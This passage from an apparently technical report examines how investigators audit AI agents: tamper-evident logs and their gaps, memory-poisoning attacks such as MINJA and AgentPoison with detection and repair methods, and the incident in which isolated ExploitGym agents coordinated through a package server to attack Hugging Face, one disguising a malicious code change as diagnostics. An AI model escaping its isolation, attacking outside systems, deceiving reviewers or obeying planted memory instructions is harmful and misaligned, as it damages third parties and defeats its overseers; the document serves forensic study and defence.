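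The checker in the repaired design confirms that the seals are numbered without gaps, that every finished interval has a closing seal, and that each entry's time falls within the interval of the key that sealed it. Without the time check, an intruder holding today's key could use it to seal an entry dated last Friday without being detected. The repaired design still does not protect the interval in which the break-in happens, so with 15-minute intervals an intruder can rewrite up to the last 15 minutes of entries.

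All three records are labelled "disputed" and quote a reply from systemd's developers denying that any of the findings was a security vulnerability, but they do not give the developers' reasons. Ubuntu's note on the truncation flaw, which Vulners reproduces, marks Ubuntu as not affected because of that dispute. Yet OpenCVE and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-31438* list proposed changes to systemd's code among the references for the forgery and truncation flaws. The working attacks matter more to an examiner than the label. A contractor who relies on a sealed journal should find out which versions of systemd wrote and checked it.

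### Events lost or altered before sealing

The Linux kernel, the core program that controls the machine, can log requests from other programs, such as requests to open a file. That log could show someone editing the agent's memory database from outside the agent, which would not be recorded in the agent's own log. But most such loggers briefly hold events in a queue before sealing them, and an event is unprotected until it is sealed. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls this delay the tamper window. An intruder who takes full control of the machine during the delay can edit the queue and remove the evidence of the break-in. Paccagnella and colleagues had already demonstrated this attack, and a faster logger called eAudit shortened the delay but did not eliminate it.

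The software remedy is to compute an event's tag before the event goes into the queue. KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues built, does this for each event but stores the tags unencrypted, so an intruder can delete recent events and put back an older tag. QuickLog2 keeps one combined tag for all events, which has the same drawback as Ma and Tsudik's. Nitro, which Zhao and colleagues built, keeps a combined tag in memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy with the log. An examiner can use the saved copies to narrow down where a change occurred, and an intruder who cannot decrypt them cannot pass one off as the current tag.

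Loggers can also lose events when the machine is overloaded. In stress tests by Nitro's developers, which involved no attacker, other loggers lost between 31% and 98% of events, while Nitro lost almost none. If a logger drops an event before computing its tag, the remaining events can still pass verification, so an examiner might see a valid log with most of the history missing. An intruder may therefore be able to hide events by keeping the machine busy, without altering the log.

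The hospital's scheduling agent probably makes too few tool calls to overload its own log. The kernel's log is at greater risk because it covers every program on the machine. The loss rates come from tests in which developers compared their own system with its competitors under deliberately heavy workloads, so they indicate possible losses more than typical ones.

### Alarms with no intruder

A log can also fail its check when nobody has tampered with it. The developer of waxseal, a free logging library for AI agents, describes a production system whose maintainers added fields to the data they hashed without giving the new format its own version label. Every old entry then failed verification. According to the same developer, the maintainers of beads, an agent-memory tool, released a database change by mistake in August 2026. When they went back to the older program, it could not open the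 newer database, and the only workaround turned off the safety checks entirely.

Both stories come from someone promoting a remedy, and the developer does not name the production system. The failure is still plausible because a hash depends on exactly which data go into it. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not describe changing the log format during a test, so their result of zero false alarms may not hold after a software upgrade.

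Waxseal stores a fingerprint of the format with each entry. If the checker doesn't recognise the format, it reports the entry as unverifiable rather than broken. It also reports failed writes separately, and distinguishes a count of zero from a missing count. The contractor's report should keep the same distinctions. If every entry before Saturday's upgrade fails the check and every entry after it passes, a changed format is a more likely explanation than an intruder. The hospital can test this by running the old version of the checker on a copy of the log.

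### Looking for a poisoned memory in an intact log

A log can pass every check even after an agent's memory has been poisoned, so an examiner needs another sign of the attack. In 2026 one researcher tested whether the order of the agent's actions could reveal it.

The test agents handled email. A planted document contained instructions for the agent to save a rule for sending messages to an outside address. In a later session, an ordinary request led the agent to retrieve and follow the rule. The detector received only the names, order and timing of the tool calls, not the message text or addresses. In its simplest form, it raised an alarm whenever the agent retrieved a memory before sending an email.

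Across 2,520 sessions with nine openly available models, this simple rule caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks, or 98%. It also flagged 40 of the other 601 sessions. Those sessions had been poisoned too, but the attack failed because a defence blocked it or the model did not carry it out. None of the sessions was ordinary work, so these results do not show how often the rule would raise false alarms in normal use.

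The set-up almost guarantees the high detection rate. If the outside address exists only in the agent's memory, and the agent can read its memory only through a tool that the log records, then a retrieval has to appear in the log before the email. The controlled experiments that met those conditions covered 87 scenarios, and in some of them the agent leaked information by sharing a document instead of sending an email. The log showed a retrieval before the leak in all 289 successful attacks. Given the set-up, this result mainly confirms that the models did not get the address some other way.

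The number 289 also overstates the precision, because many attacks repeated the same scenario. If no exceptions occur in $n$ independent scenarios, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true exception rate is about

$$\frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

The largest of the eight groups of trials had 33 scenarios with successful attacks, which gives an upper limit of 10.4%. The smallest had seven, which gives 35%. The researcher had set a target of 10% before collecting the data and reports that none of the groups met it.

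### Memory that arrives without a retrieval

In many agents, the framework selects memories and inserts them into the model's input, often before the model has done anything, so the agent never calls a tool to read its memory. If the hospital's agent worked this way and its log covered only tool calls, the log would not contain entry 6, the retrieval of the Mill Lane memory.

The researcher compared the two arrangements using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a trained version of the detector. When the agent had to call a memory tool, 39 of 60 attacks succeeded and the detector flagged all 39. When the framework inserted the memory, 57 of 60 attacks succeeded and the detector flagged none. Memory access was not the only difference, because the agent also ran on different code and had different tools, but a detector can't respond to a retrieval that is missing from the log.

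Earlier versions of the paper attributed some of the missing retrievals to models choosing not to look up an address they already had in their text. A follow-up experiment contradicted this explanation, and the latest version withdraws it. With the address already in its text, the model retrieved the rule in all 108 trials where the store contained it and in none of the 108 where the store did not. The store had not contained the rule in the earlier experiments, so there had been nothing to retrieve.

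Logged writes to memory can help identify some attacks that have no logged retrieval. In 24 of 28 such successful attacks, the agent saved something to memory before sending the email. But agents did the same in 22 of 33 legitimate tasks. In 53 successful attacks, the framework supplied the memory without logging a retrieval and the agent made no logged write, so neither pattern appeared.

The trained detector also depends on tool names. It caught 0 of 38 attacks when the researcher used a memory tool with a different name, and 33 of the same 38 after the researcher set it to treat the two names as equivalent. A software update that renames a tool could therefore disable the detector without producing an error, which is arguably worse than the false alarms that a changed hash format causes.

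### Legitimate work produces the same pattern

Honest agents also retrieve memories before sending emails, for example when they look up a deadline and then email the team about it. The researcher ran 4,160 such sessions with 13 models and no attack. The detector flagged 24.7% of them when consulting memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It flagged every session in which the agent had retrieved a memory before an email and no others. The false-positive rate therefore measured only how often honest agents check their memory before acting, which their owners usually want. Some models never retrieved a memory before an email in these tasks, while others did so in 76% to 100% of sessions.

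What this means for someone reading the alarms depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1% of sessions are attacks, that the detector catches 98% of them, and that it wrongly flags 24.7% of ordinary sessions, the lower of the two measured rates. In 10,000 sessions there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would flag 98. It would also flag about 2,445 of the 9,900 ordinary sessions. The share of alarms that are correct is

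$$\frac{0.98\times0.01}{0.98\times0.01+0.247\times0.99}=\frac{0.0098}{0.2543}\approx 3.85\%$$

This matches the paper's figure. The paper also describes the result as roughly 26 false alerts for each true one, but the correct number is about 25, because the 26 includes the true alert. At the higher false-positive rate of 57.6%, only 1.69% of alarms would be correct.

The hospital's case is worse than either example. Its agent presumably looks up an address before every referral letter, so the detector would flag every ordinary letter. With a false-positive rate of 100% and the same 1% attack rate, only 0.98% of alarms would be correct, so a flagged letter would be no more likely to come from an attack than one picked at random.

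Earlier versions of the paper recommended using the pattern as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation. The latest version withdraws that recommendation. The researcher gave agents legitimate reasons to write to clients, suppliers and auditors, and the recipient check flagged all 129 of their emails because every recipient was outside the organisation. Requiring both signs still flagged 58 emails (45%). Referral letters to outside specialists would cause the same false alarms. The researcher no longer claims that any combination of checks works in practice, and has not tested one that reads the content of messages.

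The latest version also withdraws an evaluation of 965 sessions because no file in the released data contains the results. Corrections like these make the remaining figures easier to trust, but those figures still come from one researcher who worked mostly with one type of attack.

### What a logged retrieval can establish

A framework that inserts memories into the model's text could log each insertion as a retrieval. This would remove the blind spot by showing the examiner that a memory had reached the model, without any change to the detector. It would not make the alarms more accurate, because honest sessions would contain the same entries. The entries would help after somebody has noticed harm, when the examiner is working backwards from a known letter.

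For that purpose, the log needs to contain the retrieved text as well as the tool's name. In one set of 40 successful attacks, the address had reached the agent by another route, but in 12 of them the agent looked up unrelated facts from memory before sending the email. Someone reading only the tool names could have blamed those harmless memories. When the researcher repeated an experiment with the saved text in the log, it confirmed that the agent had saved the attacker's rule in all 37 successful attacks that showed a save before the email. With similar detail, the hospital's contractor could find every retrieval that returned "14 Mill Lane" and list the letters that followed.

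Even then, the contractor would not know whether the memory had caused any particular letter. In another experiment, the framework inserted a poisoned memory in all 360 trials, usually as the top result. Agents writing meeting follow-ups obeyed it in all 60 trials, while agents preparing compliance reports obeyed it in none of 60. GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each retrieved a poisoned rule in all 20 sessions but still wrote only to the legitimate recipient.

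## Experiments on finding altered memories

The contractor can learn from an intact log which memories the agent retrieved before it wrote a letter. Counterfactual replays are needed to find out which of those memories led the agent to write 14 Mill Lane on the envelope.

Researchers test such methods by poisoning an agent themselves, so they know which memories are bad. Two attacks that recur in these tests are MINJA (Dong et al., 2025) and AgentPoison (Zhaorun Chen et al., 2024). MINJA requires only ordinary conversation, in which the attacker's questions lead the agent through intermediate reasoning steps to write a harmful record into its own memory. AgentPoison requires write access to the memory store. The attacker plants examples there and tunes a trigger phrase so that requests containing it retrieve them. MINJA is therefore memory poisoning, while AgentPoison can be direct tampering.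 Comparing the store with its logged writes could catch such tampering.

### Removing one memory and repeating the request

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a harmful event, $e=(q^*,y^*,R^*)$, where $q^*$ is the request, $y^*$ is the harmful output and $R^*$ is the set of memories the agent retrieved. At the hospital, $q^*$ is Monday's request for a cardiology referral, $y^*$ is the letter to Mill Lane, and $R^*$ might be five memories. If the log doesn't list $R^*$, the examiner can rerun the retrieval step on a copy of the store.

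The examiner then removes one memory, $m_i$, and repeats the request. The memory's influence score is the resulting drop in harm:

$$I(m_i)=h(q^*,y^*)-h\big(q^*,\,f(q^*,R(q^*,M\setminus\{m_i\}))\big)$$

In this formula, $M$ is the store, $R$ the retrieval step, $f$ the agent and $h$ a harm score, 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. If the letter goes to the right address after $m_i$ is removed, the influence is $1-0=1$, and if it still goes to Mill Lane, the influence is $1-1=0$. For several harmful events, the examiner adds up each memory's influence scores.

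Someone using this procedure must be able to recognise a harmful output, but doesn't need to know which memories are poisoned. In their tests, Tan and colleagues scored outputs by looking for the results they knew the attack produced. The hospital can do the same, because a letter to Mill Lane is easy to recognise. An agent that gave some patients slightly later appointments would be much harder to score.

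The method also looks for memories that contradict their neighbours. It treats the store as a graph in which each memory is a node and links join memories with similar meanings. A small language model judges whether two linked memories contradict each other. The anomaly score of a memory is

$$A(m_i)=\sum_{m_j\in N(m_i)} w(m_i,m_j)\,\mathrm{sim}(m_i,m_j)$$

where $N(m_i)$ is the set of neighbours, $w$ is large when two memories conflict, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how close their subjects are. A memory that disagrees with many others on the same subject gets a high score.

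Finally, the examiner puts both scores on a common scale, written $\tilde I$ and $\tilde A$, and combines them:

$$D(m_i)=0.6\,\tilde I(m_i)+0.4\,\tilde A(m_i)$$

The examiner ranks all the memories by $D$ and removes the top ones in a single batch. Removing them one by one during the audit would change the store between replays, so the result could depend on which memory the examiner started with. The published algorithm does not specify how many memories to remove, so the examiner has to choose a cut-off.

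All of this relies on the log being intact. If an intruder had edited the list of retrieved memories, the examiner might never test the altered memory. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works for their survey of agent traces and found few reports of traces being protected against modification.

### When either of two memories is enough

Removing one memory at a time fails when a second memory supports the same error. Suppose the hospital's store contains three memories about the clinic:

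- $m_1$: "cardiology referrals now go to 14 Mill Lane", which the agent saved on Friday;
- $m_2$: "posted a cardiology referral to 14 Mill Lane", which it saved after sending a letter;
- $m_3$: "the cardiology clinic is at 2 Park Street", which it saved in March and which is true.

Suppose also that the agent uses the Mill Lane address whenever it sees $m_1$ or $m_2$.

| Memories left in the store | Address on the letter | Harm score |
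|---|---|---|
| $m_1, m_2, m_3$ | 14 Mill Lane | 1 |
| $m_2, m_3$ | 14 Mill Lane | 1 |
| $m_1, m_3$ | 14 Mill Lane | 1 |
| $m_3$ | 2 Park Street | 0 |

Removing either $m_1$ or $m_2$ alone changes nothing, so $I(m_1)=I(m_2)=1-1=0$. Both memories look harmless, although removing them together would have corrected the letter.

The contradiction graph makes matters worse in this example because it in effect measures disagreement with the majority, and most of the stored memories are false. Suppose every pair of memories has a similarity of 0.9, and $w$ is 1 for a contradiction and 0 for agreement. Then $m_1$ and $m_2$ each contradict only the true memory and score 0.9, while the true memory contradicts both of them and scores 1.8. Since every influence score is zero, the true memory ranks first in the combined ranking, and the examiner would delete the only correct address. If the store had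 contained one false memory and three true ones, the false one would have scored 2.7 and the others 0.9 each.

An examiner who suspects this can remove memories in groups, for instance everything that mentions Mill Lane. Trying every pair takes 10 replays for five memories and 190 for twenty, and removing pairs would fail anyway if there were three copies of the false address. A test that needs fewer replays is to add each suspect memory, alone, to a clean copy of the store. Here, adding either $m_1$ or $m_2$ would cause the letter to go to Mill Lane, so each can cause the harm. This would not show which of them caused Monday's letter, and with two sufficient causes there may be no good answer.

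### How well the method worked

Tan and colleagues tested their method on two versions of the MINJA attack. In one, an agent answered multiple-choice questions, and the poisoned memories contained a rule for shifting the answer to a different letter whenever a question included the word "food". In the other, an agent shopped in a simulated online store, and the poisoned memories steered requests for toothbrushes to one DenTek product. They counted a shopping attack as successful only if the agent completed the purchase.

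The table gives the attack success rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Poisoned memories made up 20% of the question-answering store and 15% of the shopping agent's. The three simple baselines (random deletion and the two rows below it) each removed as many memories as the full method.

| Memories removed | Question answering | Shopping |
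|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| Chosen at random | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| Retrieved most often | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Most contradictory to their nearest neighbours | 58.0% | 78.3% |
| Highest influence score only | 32.0% | 48.3% |
| Highest anomaly score only | 46.0% | 47.2% |
| Highest combined score | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The baselines show that simply deleting memories achieves little. Replay and the graph each helped, but using only one of them left at least 32% of attacks working.

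The perfect scores depend heavily on setting the weight to 0.6. In the question-answering test, attacks succeeded 34% of the time with a weight of 0.4 and 29% with a weight of 0.8. Tan and colleagues do not describe a separate set of tasks for choosing the weight, so 0.6 may work better on these tests than on a new memory store. They averaged their results over ten runs but do not state how many questions or shopping tasks each run contained, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for the zero success rates.

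The method stopped working once poison made up about a quarter of the store. For GPT-4o, the attack success rate after removal was 0% when 20% of the question-answering store was poisoned, 60% at 25% and 90% at 50%. In the shopping test it was 0% at 15% and 86.7% at 24%. Tan and colleagues say this happens because, as in the Mill Lane example, poisoned memories begin to support one another, so removing one has little effect, and they stop looking unusual. They suggest that the owner of such a store consider rolling it back or cleaning all of it.

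Their tables also give two different success rates after removal for a DeepSeek model with 20% of the question-answering store poisoned: 10% in the main results and 0% in the results by level of contamination. The difference doesn't affect the overall pattern, but it is a reason to be careful with the exact figures. A larger limitation is that every test used MINJA, on models whose technical reports date from 2024. Tan and colleagues also did not test whether an attacker who knew about the method could get around it by planting several reworded copies of each false memory.

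### Chance results and the cost of replay

A model may give different answers to the same request, so a replay can make a harmless memory look guilty. Suppose the agent uses the wrong address in 80% of runs, and that the memory under test has nothing to do with it. A single replay without that memory has a 20% chance of producing the right address by luck. If the examiner runs three replays and blames the memory when at least two come out right, the chance of a false accusation is

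$$3(0.2)^2(0.8)+(0.2)^3=0.104$$

An examiner who tested ten harmless memories in this way should expect to blame about one of them.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the role of luck by restoring the agent to the moment just before an action and running it twice, once with its original memories and once with one memory changed. The tools, the surroundings and the model's random seed stay the same. Pan and colleagues repeat each pair three times and take a majority vote on four questions: whether the next action changed, whether the attack stopped, whether a rule violation stopped, and whether the agent now completed the legitimate task. A language model rewrites the suspect memory to remove the harmful instruction but keep the useful facts. This isolates the effect of the instruction better than deleting the whole memory would. The rewrite could also change something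 else, and Pan and colleagues discard any pair in which it does.

Replay is slow because each memory needs its own run, including every later step and tool call. Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the results of earlier replays to estimate which memories were dangerous. They found direct replay about twenty times slower than using this model, which added about 1.5 seconds to each task. That makes the model practical to use while an agent is working.

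An investigator has less need to hurry. If 40 letters went astray, the agent retrieved five memories for each, and the contractor runs every test three times, there would be 600 replays with one memory removed and 120 with none removed. At 30 seconds each, the 720 replays would take six hours on one machine. The hospital would need to run them on a copy of the agent with its tools disconnected, so that they don't post another 720 letters.

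The trained model is also less accurate than replay. Pan and colleagues tested it on MINJA, on AgentPoison and on MPBench, the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless memories, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it found 67% of the harmful memories in the MINJA tests, 73% in the AgentPoison tests and 55% in MPBench. Claude Opus 5, which had seen a few worked examples but had no special training, found 53%, 56% and 40%. Only about 4% of the memories in MPBench were harmful, so the share of flagged memories that deserved it was

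$$\frac{0.552\times0.041}{0.552\times0.041+0.10\times0.959}\approx 19\%$$

A contractor could use such a model to decide which memories to replay first, but should not delete memories based on its output alone. The model was also trained on replays that changed one memory at a time, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge miss interactions between memories. In the Mill Lane example, both poisoned memories would have been labeled harmless in the training data.

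### Poison that the agent rewrites and copies

So far, the examiner has had to find a fixed set of bad memories. But an agent keeps saving new memories while the bad ones are in its store. If the hospital's agent saves a note after every letter, each letter to Mill Lane adds another memory with the false address.

*MemoryDojo* measured this spread in 155 trajectories. In each trajectory, an agent carried out 3 to 60 tasks in order, with one memory shared across them. The tasks covered office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. The researchers added a harmful instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task, and didn't intervene again. They ran the trajectories on five memory systems that store information in different ways, including linked notes, extracted facts and a knowledge graph.

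Another model compared the stored memories with the original instruction and sorted them into exact copies, reworded versions that kept the meaning, and fragments that kept only part of it. A text search for "14 Mill Lane" would find an exact copy. It would probably miss "the heart clinic has moved to the old mill road", and would certainly miss "send cardiology letters to the same place as last week", which passes the error on without containing an address.

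The researchers then traced the source of the poison each time the agent retrieved it. They distinguished entries written in the poisoned session from descendants, which are poisoned entries that the agent wrote or changed later. The figures below cover trajectories within one kind of work, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and instructions that another model had refined for each memory system.

| Memory system | Original entries only | Both | Descendants only | Any descendant |
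|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.2% | 49.6% | 13.3% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | 62.7% | 19.8% | 17.5% | 37.3% |
| Letta | 46.5% | 52.9% | 0.6% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | 53.9% | 41.7% | 4.3% | 46.1% |
| Memora | 47.7% | 39.8% | 12.5% | 52.3% |

At least one descendant was therefore present in roughly 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved poison, or about 18% to 40% when the instructions had not been refined. An examiner who deleted only the original entries after a session with descendants would have left the descendants behind. Deleting the original entry early, before the agent acts on it, should prevent many descendants from appearing.

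An examiner who reads everything a search returns can still miss the source. In one Memora run, none of the facts the search selected contained the poison, but one harmless fact was linked to a record of the poisoned session, and the software fetched that record too. Finding a poisoned memory in the store also doesn't establish that the agent ever read it. In a Graphiti run, the store held the full instruction, but the facts the agent retrieved didn't include it.

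Most of these stores contained little besides the test tasks. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the agents retrieved and followed the poisoned entries less often. No later attack succeeded with Letta, but 45% of the trajectories with Memora still included at least one successful attack. A hospital agent with months of memories may be harder to influence than a new one, though how much harder varies greatly between systems.

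The figures on spread depend on the judging model, which was also GPT-5.6 Luna. If it mistook honest notes for fragments of the poison, it would have overcounted the descendants. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often such judges err. Two people labeled 500 records from a similar benchmark, and the paper's judge, a different model, agreed with one person on 90.6% of the labels and with the other on 91.8%. Errors of that size could change the figures in the table, but they probably wouldn't account for all of the spread.

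### False statements with nothing to detect

A poisoned memory doesn't need to contain an instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added false statements to a chat assistant's memory and measured how well it answered questions about its user. In one case the user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the false memory was a short exchange in which the assistant said there were 15. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three such exchanges in a single attempt, reusing the question's key words.

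The 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the store. Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory was the top search result for every question, and false memories made up a fifth of what the assistant read before answering.

Karunanidhi tested his own product, which screens each memory before saving it. It refused none of the 360 false statements, although in a separate test it caught 83% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material. He argues that a better filter of the same kind would also have failed, because nothing in the text distinguishes a false statement from a true one. For example, the sentence "cardiology referrals now go to 14 Mill Lane" would be ordinary if the clinic had moved.

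The product also records how each memory arrived, and ranks memories from outside sources lower. Leaving out some minor terms, a memory's ranking score is

$$w_s\times\text{similarity}+w_t\times\text{trust}$$

where the trust value is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside sources. An outside memory therefore wins if its similarity to the request is higher by more than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the standard settings, $w_t=0.15$ and $w_s=0.60$, that margin is 0.175. The false memories had an advantage of 0.32, and the ranking made no measurable difference.

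Settings of 0.35 and 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy under attack to 0.475. But in a test with no attack, when Karunanidhi labelled the genuine answers as coming from outside, the same settings cut accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042. The hospital would have the same problem, since a genuine change of address would probably arrive in an email from outside. The label is more useful to an examiner than in a ranking formula. The contractor could use it to list every address that came from outside and have someone check each one.

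These results come from one product and one set of questions about personal conversations. The attacker knew the questions in advance, which made the false memories easy to retrieve, but did not try to refine the wording of those memories. A more determined attacker would presumably do better.

These experiments also suggest that the share of the whole store that is poisoned doesn't reliably predict whether replay will work. Tan and colleagues' method broke down when about a quarter of the store was poisoned. Karunanidhi's store was only 1.2% poisoned, but each question had three false memories that supported one another, as $m_1$ and $m_2$ do in the Mill Lane example. Removing any one of them would often leave the answer wrong. An examiner should therefore count the suspect memories about the clinic and not be reassured by the thousands about other subjects.

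### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

Earlier research on document collections offers one way to deal with several false entries on the same subject. In retrieval-augmented generation, a model answers questions using documents that software fetches from a collection, much as an agent retrieves memories. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a method that starts with a question the model answered wrongly. The method fetches the most relevant documents, identifies those responsible for the error, and repeats the process without them until none of the top results is poisoned. Once $m_1$ was excluded, a second round could find $m_2$. Examining the whole collection would be slower and would wrongly flag more harmless documents, but this method needs a reliable way to recognise a responsible document in each round.

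*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a finer search. The system logs the exact text the model receives. When someone reports a wrong answer, the system masks parts of that text and reruns the model to narrow the cause down to a short span of characters. If a memory read "the clinic closes at 4 pm on Fridays and its address is 14 Mill Lane" and only the address was false, the examiner could remove the address and keep the closing time. The method checks only text the model was given, so it would not find other copies of the false text elsewhere in the store.

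Documents in a collection usually don't change, but an agent turns what it reads into new memories. After tracing an error to one memory, the contractor would still have to look for any memories the agent made from it.

### Removing, rolling back or rebuilding

Once the contractor has a list of suspect memories, the hospital can remove the bad entries, go back to an earlier copy or rebuild the memory from its records. It should first set aside an untouched copy of the store, since a repair changes the evidence.

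Removal keeps the most useful information when it works. Chen and colleagues tested it in 310 cases across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. They asked each poisoned agent to repair its memory without telling it what was wrong. A repair counted as successful only if it removed the harmful content and kept every useful memory in the test. Repairs succeeded in 56.1% of the cases in which the poisoning had worked. An examiner who already knows about Mill Lane should do better than an agent without that clue, but the result is a reason not to ask an agent to repair its own memory.

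Some entries are hard to remove because they mix good and bad information. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test with 30 harmful entries of five kinds. Entries of one kind hid an instruction inside an otherwise legitimate memory, and no automatic method removed any of these without destroying the useful part. The tool in that test sets them aside for a person to read. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes selectively weakening poisoned memories to preserve the useful knowledge around them. That may suit an agent that has to keep working, but a hospital would probably not want to keep a false address in its store, even a weakened one.

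Removal also fails if the poisoned content survives somewhere else. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists summaries, search indices and copies as places it can return from after an apparent clean-up. At the hospital, a weekly summary that mentions the clinic's "new address" could bring the error back even after someone had deleted every entry about Mill Lane.

Rolling back means replacing the whole store with a copy from before the poisoning. The agent saved the false address on Friday at 09:03, so Thursday night's backup should be clean. Restoring it removes the original entry and every entry derived from it, including those that nobody has found. The hospital also loses everything legitimate that the agent has learned since Thursday, such as a patient's request for wheelchair access. It must date the poisoning correctly, because if an earlier email had already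 planted a similar memory on Wednesday, the backup would restore it. The hospital also needs to roll back any summaries and search indices kept outside the store to the same point.

Rebuilding starts from the same clean copy and reapplies the later writes, except the poisoned ones and any derived from them, so the wheelchair request would be kept. This method requires a log that contains the exact text of each write and shows which memories contributed to it. Without those links, the examiner has to guess which of Monday's notes depended on Friday's false address. The model also has to rewrite any summary that drew on both good and bad memories, and it may word the summary differently or leave something out.

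Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tested a more selective version. Their method assumes someone has already identified the faulty memories. It follows the recorded links from each one to the claims, actions and later memories that depended on it, keeps whatever has independent support, and repeats only the steps needed to correct the final answer. In 150 test cases, it corrected the answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a language model judged what to repair. It also preserved every harmless memory. But when the researchers reused the repaired memory store, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language-model method, which repeated more of the work.

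Two of the method's rules might let errors through. The method keeps a claim if a single unaffected source supports any part of it, so a note with the clinic's correct telephone number but the wrong address could stay. It sets aside a later memory only if that memory repeats a specific detail from the faulty one, such as a number or a date. A memory like "send cardiology letters to the same place as last week" would remain active.

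If the hospital has Thursday's backup and a complete log, it could rebuild the store and lose very little. If it has the backup but no usable log, it would do better to roll back and re-enter the missing information from its appointment system. If it has neither, removal is the only option, and the contractor should then repeat the original request several times in different words, and again some days later, to check whether Mill Lane reappears. None of these repairs affects letters already posted, so hospital staff will have to go through the list of patients and send their referrals again.

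## Investigations of real incidents involving agent records

Investigators of a real incident cannot check their findings against a known answer, which a laboratory test provides. They have to work from the records that survive, and the organisation whose system caused the harm often holds most of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but many of them exchanged messages through a server meant for distributing software packages, and together they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and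 collaboration* (2026) found roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The message board served as shared memory, where agents left notes that other agents later read and acted on. It was also a large part of the evidence. OpenAI held the board, transcripts of each agent's reasoning and actions, and alerts from its own monitoring software. Hugging Face held its own server logs, from which its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

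OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing records, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI staff investigating an alert on their own network found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in, and had seen the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its own investigation. These matches are strong evidence because the two companies had kept their records separately.

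OpenAI had received earlier warnings, and the records showed the problem two weeks before the attack. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time.

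### How METR obtained the records

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request datasets. OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

OpenAI had selected the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much was missing. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly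 30% of the activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address, about 1,300 including the earlier ones. METR sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 of them to the exact action that wrote each one, and identified the likely author of six more.

Given one miss in 100, the true share of messages by missing agents could plausibly be as high as 5%. Many transcripts also had gaps or ended early, partly because the agents' software environments had been resetting. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

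The hospital's contractor could use the same test by picking letters at random from the postal service's list and looking for each one in the agent's log. But the test cannot show whether the list itself is complete. METR's sample could not include messages that someone had deleted from the board or that agents had sent by another route. METR did find agents communicating elsewhere, though it believes this was a small minority of the traffic.

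The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times in between. It then tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Most of these tests came from stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. The estimates are good enough to reconstruct a week of events, but often not precise enough to show which of two agents acted first.

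### AI models read most of the evidence

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts in six days, as many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. So METR had copies of an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour. The copies rated what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could.

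They caught several mistakes. One copy of the model left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain. It thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them, but says an investigation this large would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

Some of the model's mistakes were errors of judgement. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another copy of the model review the incident, and the copy suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the change.

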